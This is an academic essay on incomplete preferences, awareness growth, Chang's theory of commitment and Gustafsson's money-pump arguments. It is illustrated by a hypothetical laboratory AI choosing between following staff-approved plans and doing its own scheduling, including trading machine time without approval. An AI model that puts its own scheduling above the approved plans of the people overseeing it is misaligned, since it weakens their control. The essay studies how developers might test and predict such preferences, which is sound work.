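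He compares this to a calculator, which uses a small algorithm to produce each sum when needed instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers someone might enter. There is a definite answer to what it would display for 4,817 plus 2,956, even if nobody has ever entered those numbers. Similarly, an AI with a fixed procedure for weighing results against deference could have preferred N to K for years without ever comparing them.

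The calculator analogy also applies to preference gaps. A calculator that displays an error when someone divides by zero has run its procedure, and the error is as predictable as a sum. An AI's procedure might likewise compare N and K and reliably return no ranking. A calculator with no cosine key is more like an agent unaware of an option, because nobody can enter the problem. Gustafsson's account shows how a limited mind could have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that any particular agent's procedure ranks every pair.

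A working calculator also gives the same sum whichever number comes first, but a language model's answers may depend on how a question is worded. Suppose the developers describe N and K to the laboratory AI as a hypothetical choice, and it ranks N higher when they write "plan the week yourself" but K higher when they write "take the schedule away from the staff". Gustafsson limits the reply that the two phrases describe different options by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. If both phrases describe the same week, with the same experiments and the same reaction from the staff, the AI presumably has no good reason to care which phrase the developers used. It then has a different disposition for each phrase, so there is no single answer to how it would rank the options "if it compared them".

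Chance can also affect the answer, because language models usually choose each word by sampling from a probability distribution. Suppose the AI ranks N above K in 70 of 100 answers to exactly the same question. It may prefer N and sometimes slip, or it may have a gap and a tie-breaker that favors N. The developers could measure how often it slips on an easy pair, such as N and a slightly worse version of N. If it ranks N higher 99 times in 100, ordinary slips are unlikely to explain the 30 answers that favored K. Slips may be more common when the AI values two options nearly equally, but then a small improvement to N should sharply increase how often the AI ranks it higher.

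A different problem is that an AI may come to prefer N if it writes about results before deference, but K if it writes about them in the reverse order. The comparison then helps create the ranking. Gustafsson's definition might still apply if the AI always started with results when given no instruction about the order, but a single instruction could reverse such a preference.

His account therefore works well when all ordinary ways of comparing two options give the same result. When the results differ, it is more accurate to attribute several narrower dispositions to the AI, each tied to a way of posing the choice. Developers can still use these dispositions, because they mainly need to know what the AI would do under the instructions it will actually receive.

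*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) gives a general account that handles mixed cases more easily. On this account, having an attitude is mainly a matter of having dispositions that fit the ordinary stereotype of that attitude closely enough and in the right respects. An AI would fit the stereotype of preferring N quite well if it chose N under most wordings, gave reasons for it and objected to losing it, but not if it only named N in reply to one particular phrase.

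### Preference as a mental state or a pattern of choice

A preference might instead be a mental state that the agent is already in. Rabinowicz, for example, takes it to consist of favoring one option more strongly than the other. On this view, the AI can have a preference between N and K without comparing them, but it must already have some attitude to each. If it has never represented N, it has no preference between them, even if we could predict how it would rank them once someone described N.

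On the revealed-preference approach, the AI has no preference about an option N until it makes a choice that involves N. Defenders of the approach can also count the choices the AI would make, but then they too are appealing to dispositions, and they face the same problem of unstable answers.

Choices can nevertheless show how an agent divides up the possibilities. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, imagine an investor in a firm that will pay a dividend of $4, $2 or $1 a share. She will pay for an option that has value only if the dividend is $4, so she thinks $4 is possible. But when a mid-year report shows low profits, she will pay at most $1 for a share. An analyst knows that low profits could mean weak demand, which leads to a $1 dividend, or expansion, which leads to a $4 dividend. The investor wouldn't pay for the option if she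 gave expansion no chance, and she would pay more than $1 for a share after the report if she knew that expansion could explain the low profits. The analyst can infer that she doesn't connect the two.

Minardi and Savochkin do not conclude that the investor is unaware of anything. She may be saving effort or deliberately ignoring some distinctions, and their model requires her to have preferences given any event. Developers could similarly learn from an AI's choices that it ignores a distinction without learning whether it can draw that distinction.

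### Broome's case for vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in the collection Andersson and Herlitz edited, the philosopher John Broome argues that when neither of two options is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good, the explanation is always vagueness. He begins by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colors from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colors in between are borderline cases. He assumes that a vague term has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways to make it precise, and that a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

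His first argument against any other explanation uses his "collapsing principle". In the laboratory example, suppose some versions of N are definitely not better than K, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. "Better" is vague, so as N's results improve, we should reach versions for which it is unclear whether N is better than K. For these versions, it is definite that K is not better than N, but not definite that N is not better than K. According to the collapsing principle, this asymmetry makes N definitely better, but we assumed this was unclear. We avoid the contradiction if the same versions of N are borderline cases of both "better than K" and "worse than K", which leaves no room for versions that are definitely neither.

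Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions, because he accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson. Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might count as better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome replies that the example is highly contrived and that the principle may well hold in common cases. This reply is reasonable, but it means that an argument from the principle establishes only a presumption, not the proof it seemed to provide.

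Broome relies more on a second argument, that incomparability seems to come in degrees. If every weight on results from 0.2 to 0.8 is a sharpening, vagueness would produce such degrees. When N scores 10 on results, it beats K on every weight above 0.5. When it scores 14, it beats K on every weight above 0.4. As N's results improve, it beats K on more of the sharpenings and so comes closer to being definitely better. If N and K were unranked throughout this range of scores, an improvement to N would not by itself bring it any closer to being better than K. Broome allows that some other theory might explain the degrees, so he treats this argument as inconclusive too.

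### Chang's reply

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that we can settle a vague case by stipulation but not a hard one. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by deciding to count him as bald. But if we decide to count investment banking as a better career than interior design, we still face the question of how the two careers compare. She calls this remaining question "resolutional remainder".

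Chang denies that the difference arises because choosing a career is worrying and classifying an actor isn't. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled which is more beautiful, even though little depends on the answer and she may feel confident. A defender of vagueness might reply that stipulation fails only when the question is about value. Chang then asks why that should be so, and what vagueness still contributes to the explanation.

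Her objection has some force against Broome, who is writing about which option is better. It seems weaker against vagueness about what an AI prefers. Suppose the AI's answers are mixed, and the developers decide to say that it prefers whatever it picks under most wordings. That would seem to settle what the AI prefers, though not whether N is a better way to run the laboratory.

Broome and Chang also disagree about sequences of choices. Broome borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey one day and accepts a riskier one the next. On every sharpening, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the risky journey. So one of his choices was definitely wrong, though there may be no fact about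 which. Chang thinks the student may have made no mistake, because a rational person may change their mind when facing a hard choice, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

### Four readings of the same two utility functions

The two utility functions from Aumann's setting make the states easier to compare. N scores higher on u1 and K on u2, even if N's results rise from 10 to 11.

| Reading | N against K | Improved N against K |
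|---|---|---|
| One function is the AI's own, and the developers don't know which | A strict preference in an unknown direction | The same preference |
| The AI gives each function an even chance of being right | A tie at 6 | N wins by 6.5 to 6 |
| The AI has a gap | No preference | No preference |
| The AI's preferences are vague | N on u1, K on u2, and neither ranking is the true one | The same |

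If only the developers are uncertain, even odds are a reasonable forecast, but the AI will choose the same option each time apart from slips. If the AI is uncertain and maximizes expected utility, it is indifferent between N and K, so one extra point decides its choice. If the AI instead has a preferential gap between N and K, the extra point makes no difference.

A gap and a vague ranking are harder to tell apart, because an AI that acts only on definite preferences would choose the same way in either case. They differ in whether the AI prefers one of the two options at all. Suppose the ranking is vague and u1 and u2 are its only sharpenings. The statement "the AI prefers one of the two options" is then definitely true, because it is true on both sharpenings, although neither "it prefers N" nor "it prefers K" is definitely true. If the AI has a gap, the statement is false.

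### What stays fixed when a new possibility enters

An unaware agent has no utility for the missing option, so none of these readings applies to it yet. Research on growing awareness concerns how the agent should adjust once she thinks of a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two kinds of growth with the example of someone wondering what film a cinema will show. At first she considers only thrillers and comedies in French or German. Refinement occurs if she realizes that the language might be easy or difficult, which divides each possibility into smaller ones. Expansion occurs if she realizes that the film might be a drama, a possibility she had left out.

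The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had in mind, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Here P is the agent's probability before her awareness grows, and P⁺ is her probability afterwards. If she thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, she should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility receives.

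Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. A second friend points out that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, and this change is not irrational. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows, because a new possibility can alter how an agent understands the old ones.

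In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) adds two cases with the same formal structure but different answers. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer, until it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you assume has a lion on the tails side. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives each new possibility a probability of 0.2 for illustration.

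| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant singing | Not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.2 |

In the shower case, it seems right to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, which makes a tenant more likely than before. In the coin case, however, the chance of tails should stay at one half, so the lion has to lose probability to Stonehenge. The original probabilities were the same in both cases, so they can't determine which ratio to preserve. A restricted version of the rule from Steele and Stefánsson allows the right answer about the shower, but it gets the coin wrong because it keeps heads and the lion equally likely.

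Others have tried to repair or replace the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from Mahtani's cases that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how beliefs should extend to the new possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow discoveries to eliminate states the agent had thought possible. Schipper (2025) shows that someone only slightly unsure of her original probabilities may switch to different ones when she becomes aware of something new, and so appear to break the rule.

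Karni and Vierø derive their rule from the condition that the agent's preferences, given only the old possibilities, should not change. For the laboratory AI, a simple counterpart would be to keep its old options in the same order when it thinks of trading machine time. This requirement would not determine where the trade ranks among them. It might not even be reasonable, because the AI could now rank an idle laboratory higher than before, as a source of machine time to trade.

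### Attitudes to what one has not conceived

Mahtani thinks the missing factor is an attitude the agent already had towards the possibility she was unaware of. She imagines two versions of the shower story in which you suddenly learn that another tenant is singing. In one, you are visiting what looks like communal accommodation for the first time, and you are mildly surprised. In the other, Bob and his landlord are close friends who share all their news with you, and you are astonished. You had not considered another tenant in either version. Mahtani attributes the different reactions to different dispositional attitudes towards that possibility, which might even count as degrees of belief.

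Richard Bradley, whose account Mahtani criticizes, holds that "An agent can form attitudes only towards propositions that she is aware of." He could perhaps explain your surprise without any hidden attitude to the other tenant. You already believed that your friends told you everything, and that belief is enough to explain why you are astonished when the tenant turns up. Mahtani could answer that being ready to react this way is just what she means by a dispositional attitude. To that extent, they disagree about what to call the state, not about how you would behave.

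Orthodox Bayesians may not need a special theory for options an agent has never considered. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that the standard framework can accommodate growth in awareness, which she treats as becoming able to draw finer distinctions among possibilities.

The laboratory AI might have a similar disposition toward trading machine time. If it already has settled attitudes toward idle equipment and toward acting without the staff's approval, its ranking of the trade may follow from those attitudes once someone describes the trade. If every fair description leads to the same ranking, there is little harm in saying that the AI had the preference all along. But Mahtani does not extend her account to radically new concepts or transformative experiences. If the AI needed further training to understand an option, the training might also change how it weighs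 results against deference, so its later answer would be poor evidence of its earlier preferences.

An agent can also expect its awareness to grow without knowing what it will become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson propose that its current probability for a claim should equal the probability it expects to have once it is more aware. An agent that violates this rule can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Similarly, they suggest that if an agent predicts that greater awareness alone would reverse one of its preferences, it arguably has a reason to reverse that preference now. An AI that expected to favor N after thinking of more ways to use the laboratory would then have some reason to favor N already. This reason no longer applies if the AI also expects retraining to alter its judgment, because the principle assumes that only its awareness changes.

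## Whether later choices fill a gap

Suppose the staff offer the laboratory AI a choice between following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N), and it takes N. If it had a gap between the two, the choice may seem to have closed it. But at least four different things could have happened:

- **Revelation**: the AI already ranked N above K, perhaps only as a disposition, and the choice brought this out.
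- **Picking**: something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, decided the matter, and the gap remains.
- **Commitment**: the AI committed itself to some feature of N, such as the better results, and so acquired a reason to choose N that it did not have before.
- **Formation**: making the choice changed the AI's dispositions, so that it now tends to choose N, with or without a new reason.

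### Three tests

The developers can offer the same choice again under different wordings. They can also offer N against a slightly improved K, or delete the AI's record of its first choice and repeat the original offer.

| What happened | N or K again | N or a slightly improved K | N or K, without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | N | N, unless the preference was slight | N |
| Picking | Either | Either | Either |
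| Commitment | N, while the commitment lasts | N, unless the new reason is weak | Either, if the commitment existed only in the record |
| Formation | Usually N | Usually N, unless the change was slight | Usually N, if the change lies outside the record |

One repetition proves little, because an AI that picks at random takes N again half the time. It would take N five more times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. If the AI still takes N after K is improved, that also rules out indifference, since an indifferent AI would always take the improved K.

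If the AI still reliably chooses N without the record, either it ranked N higher from the start or the first choice changed something besides the record. The developers can find out which by running a copy of the AI that they saved before the first choice, a test that is impossible with a person. If the copy also reliably chooses N, the AI ranked N higher from the start.

An AI might also stay with N because of inertia. To check, the staff could assign N to a copy that never chose it. If that copy holds on to N just as firmly, then already having N, rather than having chosen it, explains the behavior.

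Refusing a *worse* version of K is also weak evidence that the earlier choice filled the gap. An AI that remembers picking N might refuse the worse K only to avoid ending up with less than it could have had, even if the gap between N and K remains. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) accepts that picking can change a person's later reasons in this way, but she calls picking "the rational equivalent of a coin flip" and thinks commitment involves more.

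### Creating a reason when reasons run out

Chang introduces commitment with a puzzle. Someone has to choose between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist. She has investigated both careers thoroughly and is practically certain that her reasons don't settle the matter. More deliberation should then be pointless, yet it seems appropriate. But a diner who can't decide between chicken pot pie and roasted squab may as well just pick. Chang thinks the greater importance of a career doesn't explain the difference, because the reasons don't settle the choice in either case.

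Her solution is that deliberation can have two stages. A person first weighs her *given* reasons, which come from facts about the options or from her desires. If these don't settle the choice, she can create a *voluntarist* reason by taking some consideration to be a reason. She might take the thrill of performing as a reason to join the circus, or even her cousin's whim that she should. Her given and voluntarist reasons together may then favor the circus. Creating such reasons is part of making herself into a particular kind of agent, which most people do when they choose a career but not when they choose what to have for dinner.

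The thrill of performing already counted at the first stage, so this looks like double counting. Chang replies that one consideration can provide two reasons if they have different sources, much as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. The analogy shows how there could be two reasons, but someone who doubts that the will is a source of reasons still has no grounds for believing in the second one.

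Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) argues more directly that commitments can create reasons. In her example, you are dating Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before you commit to him, emptying it seems like the nurses' job, but afterwards you may see it as something you have a reason to do. Chang argues that an intention could not produce this reason, since intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to cut it off. She compares commitment to stipulating that the invented word "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", which makes the word mean that for you.

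The Harry case does not seem decisive, because formation would also explain it. Perhaps your attachment to Harry changed how the bedpan strikes you without creating a new reason. Chang would answer that a change in your attitudes can't explain why you really have the new reason, and a skeptic would deny that you have it.

Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) applies the theory to options that are on a par. A person facing such options can either commit to one or *drift* into one, for instance by going to law school because it is the path of least resistance. Both responses are rational, but only commitment gives her a new reason. She can withdraw the commitment "even in the next moment", and the gap it closed could then open again.

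### Whether willing can make anything right

The best-known objection to such theories is that they let people justify anything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised it against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that all practical reasons come from the will. If willing creates reasons, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to murder his rival simply by willing one.

Chang replies that given reasons come first. In her 2009 account, a person can create a voluntarist reason only when her given reasons have run out. The Mafioso's given reasons clearly count against murder, so he can't create a reason for it. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* relaxes this condition, so that a person can also create a reason when her given reasons favor one option but it is indeterminate by how much. The Mafioso may then acquire some reason to harm his rival, but it can never outweigh his given reasons against doing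 so.

This seems a good answer to the charge that anything goes. Some arbitrariness remains, since Chang agrees that people have no reason to create one voluntarist reason rather than another. That is harmless when choosing between two ways of tying shoelaces, but harder to accept in another of her examples, where a penniless parent can either keep an only child or give him up to a loving, wealthy family. Two parents with the same given reasons could create opposite reasons, and neither would be making a mistake.

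Schaab (2019) raises a different problem in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*. If a person can drop a commitment just by willing to, it is unclear how she could ever break one, because whenever she acted otherwise she would have stopped being committed. But it must be possible to violate a genuine reason. Schaab therefore proposes that committing means holding oneself accountable, as one person holds another to a promise. Failing to do what one committed to do is then different from releasing oneself from the commitment.

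Chang might reply that you can tell whether a commitment persists by how things strike you. If you leave the bedpan full but still see it as your responsibility, you still have the commitment and have failed to act on it. Schaab doubts that Chang's theory can distinguish deciding not to act on a commitment from withdrawing it. The same question would arise if the laboratory AI committed to N and took K a week later. Unless it treated choosing K as a lapse, perhaps by reporting it or returning to N, there would be little reason to say that the commitment had survived.

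### What could play the part of commitment in an AI

Chang does not think machines can do what people do in hard choices. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports her view that machines can't exercise this ability *for us*. That would be true even if an AI could make its own commitments, just as one person can't commit on another's behalf. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* attributes to her the stronger view that machines can never have this ability.

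Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify a choice between incommensurable options, let alone resolve it, because they are designed as optimizers. This is plausible for a system that reduces all its objectives to one score, since the score ranks every pair of options. An AI that kept the two utility functions from Aumann's setting separate could at least detect that they rank N and K differently. It would still have to distinguish a real gap in its preferences from uncertainty about the right weights.

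An AI could have something that works much like a commitment, whether or not it creates genuine reasons. It would take effect only when the AI's existing preferences left two options unranked. It would give some feature of one option more weight, in that choice and in later ones, and the AI could drop it. A note in the AI's files such as "When nothing else settles a choice, results count for more" might do all this.

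Chang would call the note a policy of treating something as a reason, and she argues that such a policy is not a commitment. Either results already deserved the extra weight before the AI wrote the note, or they don't deserve it and the AI is only pretending that they do. This matters for working out what the AI has reason to do, but the developers may need only the policy to predict its choices.

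We can model such a policy as a choice of weights that lie between those in the AI's two functions. An AI committed to results might give results a weight of 0.6 and deference 0.4, and so prefer N, while one committed to deference might swap the weights and prefer K. Neither commitment can make the AI choose an option that both functions rank below K, such as one that scores 1 on results and 1 on deference. This matches the limit Chang places on voluntarist reasons.

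But the limit depends on the AI's own preferences, which can have a gap where the given reasons have none. If K is clearly the better way to run the laboratory but the AI's two functions don't reflect this, the AI could commit to N without going against any of its preferences. On Chang's theory, it would still have most reason to choose K. Her reply to the Mafioso objection is therefore about what an agent can justify, and developers can't rely on it to limit what an AI with flawed preferences will commit to.

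### Every gap can close in either direction

A *partial order* is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked and has no ties between different options. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has a completion, which keeps all the existing preferences and ranks every remaining pair. In *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, Abul Naga and Papi (2019) use this theorem in a theory of how people come to have complete preferences. They handle ties by letting one option represent each group of equally good ones. For example, a conductor who is indifferent among the cellists needs to compare only one of them with the violinists and flautists.

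With finitely many options, the proof is short:

1. Take an unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y.
2. Add whatever transitivity now requires. Anything that was above x, for instance, must also go above y.
3. Repeat until no unranked pair remains.

Step 2 can't contradict an existing preference, because that would require y to have been above x already. Step 1 could equally have put y above x, so for any gap between x and y, at least one completion ranks x higher and at least one ranks y higher.

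The number of completions grows quickly. If the AI ranks nine older options from best to worst and has no preference between N and any of them, N can go in ten places: above them all, below them all, or in one of the eight spaces between neighbors. Allowing N to tie with an older option adds nine more rankings.

Now suppose the AI ranks three versions of K among themselves and three versions of N among themselves, but ranks no version of K against any version of N. A completion puts all six in order, and it is determined by which three places go to the versions of K. There are therefore 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 completions. Abul Naga and Papi note that n options with no ranking among them have n! completions, so ten such options have 3,628,800.

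Richard Jeffrey's weaker requirement is that an agent *could* fill its preference gaps consistently. Szpilrajn's theorem shows that any partial order meets this requirement as far as transitivity is concerned, so knowing that the AI meets it doesn't help the developers predict whether the AI will end up preferring N.

### How the order of offers can decide the ranking

N+ is again self-scheduling with slightly better results. The AI prefers N+ to N and has a gap between K and each of them. Suppose formation occurs, so every pick becomes a lasting preference, and the AI also adopts any preferences that follow by transitivity. In the first week, its instructions happen to emphasize results, which breaks any tie in favor of self-scheduling. In the second week, they emphasize the staff, which breaks any tie in favor of K.

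| First week | Second week | Final ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Offered K or N, takes N | Offered K or N+, takes N+ | N+, N, K |
| Offered K or N+, takes N+ | Offered K or N, takes K | N+, K, N |

When the staff offer N first, the AI's choice that week also settles its choice the following week. The AI now prefers N to K and already preferred N+ to N, so it must prefer N+ to K whatever the instructions emphasize. When the staff offer N+ first, K and N are still unranked in the second week, and the AI picks K. The AI and its instructions are the same in both rows, but it ends up ranking N and K in opposite orders. The remaining completion, with K above both, results if the two weeks' instructions are swapped and the staff offer N+ first.

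The effects could reach beyond scheduling if the AI generalizes from its choices. Choosing N over K implies a weight of more than 0.5 on results. Choosing N+ over K and then K over N implies a weight between about 0.47 and 0.5. If the AI applied such a weight everywhere, the wording of two weeks' instructions would affect every task in which results conflict with deference.

### Learning until the ranking is complete

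Abul Naga and Papi model a person who begins without preferences and ends with a complete ranking. They make four assumptions about how she learns:

- At every stage her preferences form a partial order.
- At the start she ranks no two options.
- Once she has a preference, she keeps it.
- As long as any pairs are unranked, each stage reduces their number by exactly one.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so her ranking is complete after that many stages and never changes after that. Three options take three stages, and ten take 45. Abul Naga and Papi prove that the possible ways of learning are exactly the paths from no ranking to a complete one that add one pair at a time.

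This result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, especially the fourth, which says that her indecision falls at every stage until none is left. Abul Naga and Papi suggest that she keeps learning because the benefit of ranking another pair outweighs the cost. If a stage can instead settle several pairs or none, her preferences can remain incomplete. The laboratory AI fits only this looser version when the staff offer N first, because one pick then settles two pairs. If she can also reverse earlier preferences, she can move from a path towards one complete ranking to a path towards another.

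Real people don't always satisfy the assumptions. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, a few people's choices seemed to become less complete as the session went on, although that may have been noise.

"Learning" also has a broad meaning here, which includes attending a lecture and responding to persuasive marketing or to the way someone frames a choice. So a person who ends up with a complete ranking hasn't necessarily discovered anything about her options.

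One of Abul Naga and Papi's applications suggests a test. They imagine someone who takes the first satisfactory option on a list, where an option is satisfactory if she prefers nothing else to it. At the start she has no preferences, so every option is satisfactory and she takes the first. As she acquires preferences, fewer options remain satisfactory, until only one is left and the order of the list no longer matters. If the laboratory AI breaks ties by taking the first option, the developers could check whether the order of N and K matters less after each week's choice. A weakening effect would suggest that the gap is closing, but it wouldn't show whether commitment or formation was responsible.

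### What has to persist

A choice can fill a gap only if something carries its effect forward to later choices. In an AI built on a language model, this could be the context (the text the model is processing), a stored memory, or the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model).

If the record of the first week is only in the model's context, it may well influence the second week's choice, because the model can read that it took N and may try to be consistent. That influence ends once the developers start a new context without the record, so the first choice fills the gap for one conversation at most.

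A stored memory can bring the effect into later contexts. The note "Took N in the first week" records a pick and might make the AI repeat it. "Results count for more when nothing else settles a choice" is closer to a commitment, because it also applies to choices the AI hasn't yet faced. Neither note has any effect if the system fails to retrieve it. Two copies of the AI with identical weights but different notes could also rank N and K in opposite ways. Developers who said that the AI prefers N would then have to specify which copy they meant, and with which memory.

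A change to the weights lasts longest and reaches every copy that uses them. But choosing N doesn't change the weights by itself. Someone has to train the model further, and how they select the training data can matter more than the choices themselves. If the AI picks between N and K at random for a year, and the developers then train it on the weeks in which it finished the most experiments, it will have chosen N in most of those weeks. The new model may then reliably choose N, even with no record of the earlier choices and even though the old model had a gap throughout. To detect this, the developers would need to keep the old weights and offer both models the same choices between N and K.

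## Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences

The laboratory AI could permanently keep the gap in its preferences between following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N). Defenders of money-pump arguments think this would be irrational, because some series of offers would lead the AI to pay for something it could have kept for free.

The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. In the opening example of *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. She pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the contract she started with, $60 poorer. The laboratory AI's preferences aren't cyclic, so a pump against it has to work differently.

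### Two swaps and a small loss

Suppose the staff charge the AI fees in machine time, and each fee lowers its results by one point. The two utility functions from Aumann's setting score its options as follows.

| Option | Results | Deference | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| K−, which is K after one fee | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| K−−, which is K after two fees | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
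| N | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| N−, which is N after one fee | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The AI would rather not pay fees, so it strictly prefers K to K−, K− to K−−, and N to N−. But it has a gap between every version of K and every version of N in the table.

The simplest pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two steps. The AI holds K, and the staff offer to swap it for N. If the AI accepts, they offer to swap N for K−. Maximality permits both swaps, since the AI prefers neither K to N nor N to K−. If it makes both, it ends up with K−, although it could have kept K by refusing the first offer. An AI indifferent between K and N would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer N to K−.

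Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and points out that it doesn't force the loss. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Here maximality also permits the AI to keep K, or to stop at N, in which case the staff have only exchanged N for K. If the AI tossed a fair coin at each offer, it would end up with K− one time in four.

### From a possible loss to a rule of caution

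Gustafsson argues that the AI should nevertheless refuse the first swap:

1. Swapping K for N and then N for K− is an irrational sequence of choices, because the AI knows from the start that it could simply keep K.
2. If the AI's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational, because K is no longer available by then and the AI has no preference between N and K−.
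4. So the first swap is irrational if the AI goes on to make the second.
5. Whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what the AI in fact does later, so the swap is irrational even if the AI would have stopped at N.

Under the resulting rule of caution, an agent should keep what it has if moving on would leave it choosing between a slightly worse version of the same thing and something it doesn't prefer to what it has. An AI that follows this rule is never exploited by the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson uses the same rule to build another pump that forces a loss.

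### The Precaution Money Pump

The AI again starts with K. The staff will make up to four offers, and the AI knows all of them in advance.

| Offer | If the AI accepts | If the AI declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends with K− | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It ends with K−− | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It ends with N | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | It ends with N− | It keeps K |

The AI works out what to do by starting from the last offer, a method called backward induction.

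- **Offer 4**: the AI has a gap between N− and K, so it might accept or decline.
- **Offer 3**: the AI can take N or move on to a choice between N− and K. It doesn't prefer K to N, and N− is worse than N, so the rule of caution requires it to take N.
- **Offer 2**: declining would therefore get it N. It has a gap between K−− and N, so it might accept or decline.
- **Offer 1**: the AI can take K− or move on, which might get it K−− or N. It doesn't prefer N to K−, and K−− is worse than K−, so the rule of caution requires it to take K−.

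The AI therefore pays a fee at the first offer, although it could have kept K for free by declining all four offers. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could threaten the agent with a long series of such pumps and demand a large sum up front to leave it alone.

Gustafsson's proof needs the AI to be rational, and to trust its own rationality, only at offers it can reach without an irrational choice. This answers the objection that backward induction assumes too much because an AI that has already chosen irrationally may do so again. Suppose the AI could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. The rule of caution would make it irrational to decline offer 3, so it couldn't reach offer 4 that way, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that it could reach only the first three. It would then take N at offer 3 and might accept or decline offer 2, so the rule would make it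 irrational to decline offer 1, which again contradicts the assumption. Finally, suppose it could reach only the first two. Declining offer 2 would then be irrational, so the AI would take K−− there, which is worse than the K− it could have taken at offer 1. So rationality requires it to accept the first offer.

### The premises

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists ten premises for this argument.

| Premise | What it amounts to |
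|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent takes its predicted later choices into account, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to give up an option and then take a worse version of it, as in the two swaps above |
| Rational Decomposition | If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational |
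| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other |
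| Possibility | The series of offers could occur |
| Preferential Invulnerability | If preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation |

The pump needs symmetry because the AI's gap has to survive two fees on K and one on N. Gustafsson accepts symmetry on the grounds that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and this perplexity should remain if either option gets slightly worse. In the laboratory model, symmetry holds if fees can be as small as we like, but it can fail if the smallest fee is a whole point. For example, a version of K that scores 3 on results and 4 on deference beats N on u2 by only 3.8 to 3.6. One fee on this version gives the AI a strict preference for N, while the gap survives one fee on N. The Precaution Money Pump doesn't work on this pair, whichever option the AI starts with.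 That isn't much protection, though, since the gap between N and the original K is wide enough for the pump to work.

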